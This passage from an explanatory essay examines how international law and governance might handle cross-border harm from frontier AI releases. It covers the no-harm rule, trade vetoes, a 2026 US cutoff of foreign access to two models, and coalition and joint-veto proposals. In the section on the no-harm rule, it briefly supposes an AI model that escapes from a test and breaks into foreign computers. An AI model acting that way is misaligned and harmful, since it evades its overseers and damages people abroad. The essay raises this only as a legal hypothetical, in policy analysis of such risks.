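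In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two paper-pulp mills on their shared river without following the steps in a 1975 treaty. The International Court of Justice agreed in 2010 that Uruguay had failed to notify and negotiate properly. But it found no proof that the one mill in operation had illegally polluted the river, and it refused to order the mill's removal. The court also said that general international law requires an environmental assessment of any industrial project that might do significant harm across a border, so countries without a treaty like Espoo have this duty too.

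The same court gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, after Vanuatu led a campaign for one in the UN General Assembly. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the judges unanimously treated the duty to prevent significant cross-border environmental harm as one that each country owes to all others. A summary on Mondaq says that due care includes regulating private companies, monitoring them and enforcing the rules. A government couldn't excuse itself by blaming a private company for the emissions.

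| Source | Whom does it bind? | What can a threatened country get? |
|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter* (1941) | Canada and the United States | Compensation and limits on the fumes |
| Espoo Convention (1991) | Its members | An assessment, consultation and public comment |
| 2001 articles | Nobody, except where they restate existing law | Notice, consultation and perhaps a temporary suspension |
| *Pulp Mills* (2010) | Argentina and Uruguay | A ruling that its neighbour broke the procedure |
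| Climate opinion (2025) | Nobody directly | An authoritative statement of duties that bind every country |

Pemmaraju (2023), who guided the commission's work on the 2001 articles, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only "took note" of them. They have never become a treaty. The law firm Freshfields says the climate opinion isn't binding either, but carries significant weight as an interpretation of binding law.

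### Does the no-harm rule cover an AI model?

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". In the International Law Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the weapons explode by accident, but not the danger that their owner uses them in a war.

A model that escapes from a test and breaks into foreign computers looks more like the accident. A criminal's use of Kestrel looks more like the war, because it follows from a person's decision. The commission was thinking of a government's policy decisions, though, so a lawyer for the victims could argue that a private criminal is different. It is also unclear whether locked hospital files count as a physical consequence. A pathogen that someone designed with a model's help certainly would, but that harm would also depend on a person's decision to make it.

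An older case avoids some of these difficulties. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It said that a country must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other countries' rights. This principle would fit fairly well if an American data centre were running Kestrel for someone attacking Kenyan hospitals and the US government knew. It would be a poor basis for objecting before Kestrel is released, because no attack would have happened yet.

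Most of the legal work on this question concerns cyberattacks in general. Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argued in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021) that several existing duties, including the no-harm rule, require governments to protect other countries from harm done through computers. France regards due diligence online as an obligation, but Britain said in 2021 that there wasn't yet enough state practice to establish a specific binding rule.

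Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. Neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction, so Kenya could sue them there only with their consent or under a treaty that allowed it. The notification procedure in the 2001 articles also suits a dam better than a model. A dam affects the few countries downstream, but Kestrel could attack a hospital anywhere, so the US government would have to notify nearly every country and might then wait six months for replies. The developer might have replaced the model by then.

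### Can a country keep a dangerous product out?

A country can veto a technology at its own border instead of relying on the exporter's government. The clearest model is the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms, such as genetically altered seeds, that took effect in 2003. Under its "advance informed agreement" procedure, the exporter must notify the importing country and describe the organism before the first shipment of a new kind of seed for planting. The importing country has 270 days to accept the seed, accept it with conditions, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. A failure to reply does not count as consent, and the country may refuse even if scientists are unsure how much harm the seed could do.

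More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, but not the United States, Canada or Argentina, which all export modified crops. In 2003 those three complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Union had stopped approving such crops. In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a WTO panel found that the EU had in effect suspended approvals between 1999 and 2003, causing "undue delay". It also ruled against bans in six member countries because the bans weren't based on proper risk assessments.

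The panel didn't decide whether the crops were safe, and it didn't object to requiring approval before sale. It declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because the complaining countries hadn't joined it. An importing country may therefore comply with one treaty and still lose a case under another. Under the WTO's food and health rules, a country is much less likely to lose a case if it rejects a product and gives scientific reasons than if it never makes a decision.

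An AI model would probably fall under different trade rules from a seed, because it is more like a service. As Trager, Harack and colleagues explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the main trade treaties let countries restrict imports to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they don't use safety as a pretext for protecting their own companies. A restriction may have to pass a "necessity test", in which judges consider how important its aim is, how much it helps, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available.

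The United States failed part of such a test in 2005, in a dispute with Antigua over online gambling. The WTO's appeal judges accepted that a ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States hadn't shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A government that blocked Kestrel but left an equally dangerous domestic model on sale would have the same problem.

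An importing country's veto works well for aircraft, because a plane can't crash in a country without entering its airspace. In March 2019, many governments grounded the 737 MAX in their airspace before the FAA did. A veto works much less well for Kestrel. If Kenya refused the model and the developer blocked every Kenyan account, a criminal in another country could still use it against the Nairobi clinic, but the clinic's own staff could no longer use it to find the security holes first. A veto is more useful against harms that depend on local users, such as a chatbot giving Kenyan patients dangerous advice.

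### The June order, seen from abroad

A country's power to refuse a foreign model doesn't let it make anyone supply one. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without asking them or their governments. According to HSF Kramer, this was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

The order may have given foreign users some protection. If criminals really could have got past all of Fable's safeguards, hospitals abroad were among the likely victims. But when Mythos 5 came back, it went only to approved American organisations. A foreign bank running the same faulty software as an American one was just as exposed but couldn't use Mythos 5 to repair it.

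In the earlier example, switching Fable off cost users $50 million a day and was worthwhile above a 5% chance of $1 billion in daily damage. Now suppose $30 million of the daily loss falls on foreigners. Officials who ignored that loss but counted all of the damage would switch the model off above a 2% chance. If they also ignored foreign damage, and that was 60% of the total, the threshold would return to 5%. Ignoring both doesn't change the decision in this case, because foreigners bear 60% of the loss and 60% of the damage.

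The no-harm rule wouldn't have helped the people who lost access, because it doesn't give them a right to a service. HSF Kramer says the episode raises real concerns about whether companies outside the United States should rely on American AI. Some of these companies will presumably look for a supplier whose government is less likely to cut them off, or download a model that nobody can withdraw.

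### If one country refuses, who fills the gap?

A veto may also send the dangerous activity somewhere else. For example, companies may move to avoid stricter rules, which Bengio and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage. United Nations University warns that badly coordinated rules for AI could lead to a "race to the bottom", as quick gains take priority over safety. Lancieri adds in *AI regulation* that both governments and companies can use regulation strategically in this competition.

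There is some evidence from other industries that regulation in one country moves harm abroad. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986 in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008). Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most. Stricter American rules had shifted some production, and probably some pollution, across the border.

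A frontier AI developer can't move as easily, because it needs scarce chips, a lot of electricity, and staff who may not want to emigrate. Moving also doesn't help if the law covers models sold in a market regardless of where the developer is based, as the EU's AI Act does. The company can then avoid the law only by staying out of that market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new version of its Llama model from the EU because it found the rules unpredictable.

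Foreign rivals are the bigger problem, because no American agency can order a Chinese developer to keep its weights private. The best open AI models trail the best closed ones by only about six months, according to Astral Codex Ten's estimate.

Suppose that publishing Kestrel's weights would let criminals do $1 billion of damage a month. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model after six months, blocking Kestrel's release prevents $6 billion of damage in total. Even that temporary delay is valuable, and more so if hospitals use it to repair their systems. But the regulator should review its refusal after about six months, because by then it may only be keeping American users from a capability that everyone else has.

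The six-month gap is an overall estimate, so a foreign model might trail by less in hacking and by more in virology. A refusal can also lengthen the gap, because rivals can't distil a model that stays inside the company. But a foreign substitute may have weaker safeguards than the model the regulator refused.

Two governments that both suffer from dangerous releases have some reason to cooperate. Suppose countries A and B each have a developer ready to publish the weights of an equally capable model. Publishing brings the developer's country a benefit of 100. The first publication does 120 of harm to each country, but a second adds none, since attackers need only one copy.

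| | B refuses | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 0, B 0 | A −120, B −20 |
| A publishes | A −20, B −120 | A −20, B −20 |

If A expects B to refuse, A does best by refusing too. If A expects B to publish, the harm will happen anyway, so A would rather publish too and take the 100. Each government will refuse if it trusts the other to refuse, so an agreement between them wouldn't need heavy penalties, but each would need a reliable way to check what the other was about to publish.

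Such an agreement might not protect other countries. If a release did 60 units of harm to A, 60 to B and 200 to other countries, A and B would both publish and gain 40 each, while the others lost 200. Kenya, for example, can't count on an agreement between the United States and China to protect it unless the danger is also serious for those two countries.

### Which decisions need more than one country?

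Governments can reduce these problems by agreeing on only some issues. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes four reasons to handle an issue internationally: harm crosses borders, companies can move to escape the rules, some governments lack the means to regulate, or countries' rules are incompatible. It compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits from international work on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and overseeing companies that rent out computing power. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, chip distribution and reducing bias.

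The nine areas don't include the decision to release a model, but the same four reasons are relevant to it. All four favour sharing the tests, since few governments can afford to examine a frontier model and repeating the work in fifty countries would be wasteful. The case for sharing the final decision depends on the kind of release. A developer can offer a hosted model in one country and withhold it from another, so governments can make different choices about local harms. But a home government that lets a developer publish a model's weights has in effect decided for every other country too.

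Bengio and colleagues note that coordination also has drawbacks. It limits each country's sovereignty, allows fewer experiments with different rules, and can take years to negotiate. The main proposals differ in how much of the decision they take away from the home government.

| Arrangement | Who decides about a release? | What remains unsolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Each government | A government can still ignore harm abroad |
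| Mutual recognition | The first government to approve | Its mistakes spread to the others |
| Certification tied to trade | Each government, under common minimum rules | Countries that can do without the market |
| Coalition of democracies | Each member | Harm to and from countries outside |
| Joint veto | Several governments together | Delay and political vetoes |

Shared standards are the easiest to agree on. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes common risk categories, modelled on the seven-level scale for nuclear accidents. That scale lets governments describe an accident in the same terms but doesn't oblige anyone to close a reactor. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU set up a network of government AI safety institutes to work on testing methods. Kenya, a founding member, can learn about dangerous models through the network even though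 it can't block them.

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's approval instead of repeating the tests. American and European aviation regulators have long done this for much of their work. After the 737 MAX crashes, however, the European regulator insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. Recognition saves the most effort when the first regulator is good, but if that regulator makes a mistake, the harm grows with the number of countries that accept its approval.

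### Tying trade to certification

To create a stronger incentive, Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries instead of companies or models. A country would qualify if its laws met minimum standards and its regulator could enforce them. The standards might require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

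Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits each country's safety oversight but can't ground planes. If the oversight falls short, the FAA can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues admit that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

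The proposal's cleverest idea is to make enforcement a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the burden to others. Under this scheme, a member that kept trading with the offender would lose its own certificate, so members would cut off trade by default.

The threat of losing access to the members' market works only if that market is big enough. A country that earns 30 a year by selling AI abroad, and would pay 20 a year to meet the standards, will join if all its customers belong. If only half of them do, staying out costs it 15 a year, less than the 20 it would pay to join, so it stays out. China could also keep selling in its huge home market. An importer can inspect an aircraft much more easily than it can find out which AI model helped write a piece of software, particularly if the model's weights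 are free to download.

Inspectors might also learn valuable secrets, so Trager and colleagues would have governments inspect their own leading developers. That makes the plan more acceptable to the United States and China, but it relies on each country to report honestly on its own companies. Smaller countries could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them.

### A coalition, or a vote for everyone?

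Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would adopt compatible safety standards, and their regulators would learn from one another. The coalition would start with close allies and admit other countries that met its conditions. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so members would have no joint veto.

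The coalition could make its members' vetoes more effective by keeping chips from China. If that widened the gap between closed American models and open Chinese ones from six months to twelve, blocking the release of Kestrel's weights would prevent $12 billion of damage instead of $6 billion. But the policy also gives China less reason to cooperate when its own developers are about to publish something dangerous. Trager and colleagues see a similar trade-off in any club of like-minded countries, which can act faster and share more secrets but has less legitimacy elsewhere.

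Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic's commercial interests and its need for better relations with the US government. It also objects that he would ban fully autonomous weapons only at home, although their dangers cross borders. Amodei defends using them against foreign attack, citing Ukraine's defence against Russia. Yao and Guo work in a country that the coalition would cut off from chips, so they aren't neutral either. Still, a coalition whose members each count only harm to their own citizens would repeat the first regulator's mistake of ignoring harm to outsiders, even though it would cover more countries.

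A joint international veto would deal with that mistake by giving the people at risk some say through their own governments. How well it worked would depend on the voting rule. Suppose ten countries each have a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless model, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can block it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Requiring six votes to block would make wrongful refusals very rare, but the countries most exposed to a danger could then lose the vote. A country with its own AI industry might also vote against a foreign rival for commercial reasons.

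Neither the US nor China seems likely to accept a joint veto soon. In September 2025 the US government told the UN that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation two months earlier, but cooperating is a much smaller commitment than letting other countries block a Chinese model.

A national law could give other countries a voice without waiting for a treaty. If Congress adopted the 14-day hold on publishing weights, the agency could send the test results to trusted foreign institutes on the first day. Congress could require the agency to count harm abroad and to answer any serious objection in writing before the hold ended. This would be far quicker than the six months in the 2001 articles. American officials and judges would still decide, but they would at least have heard from countries such as Kenya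 before an irreversible release.
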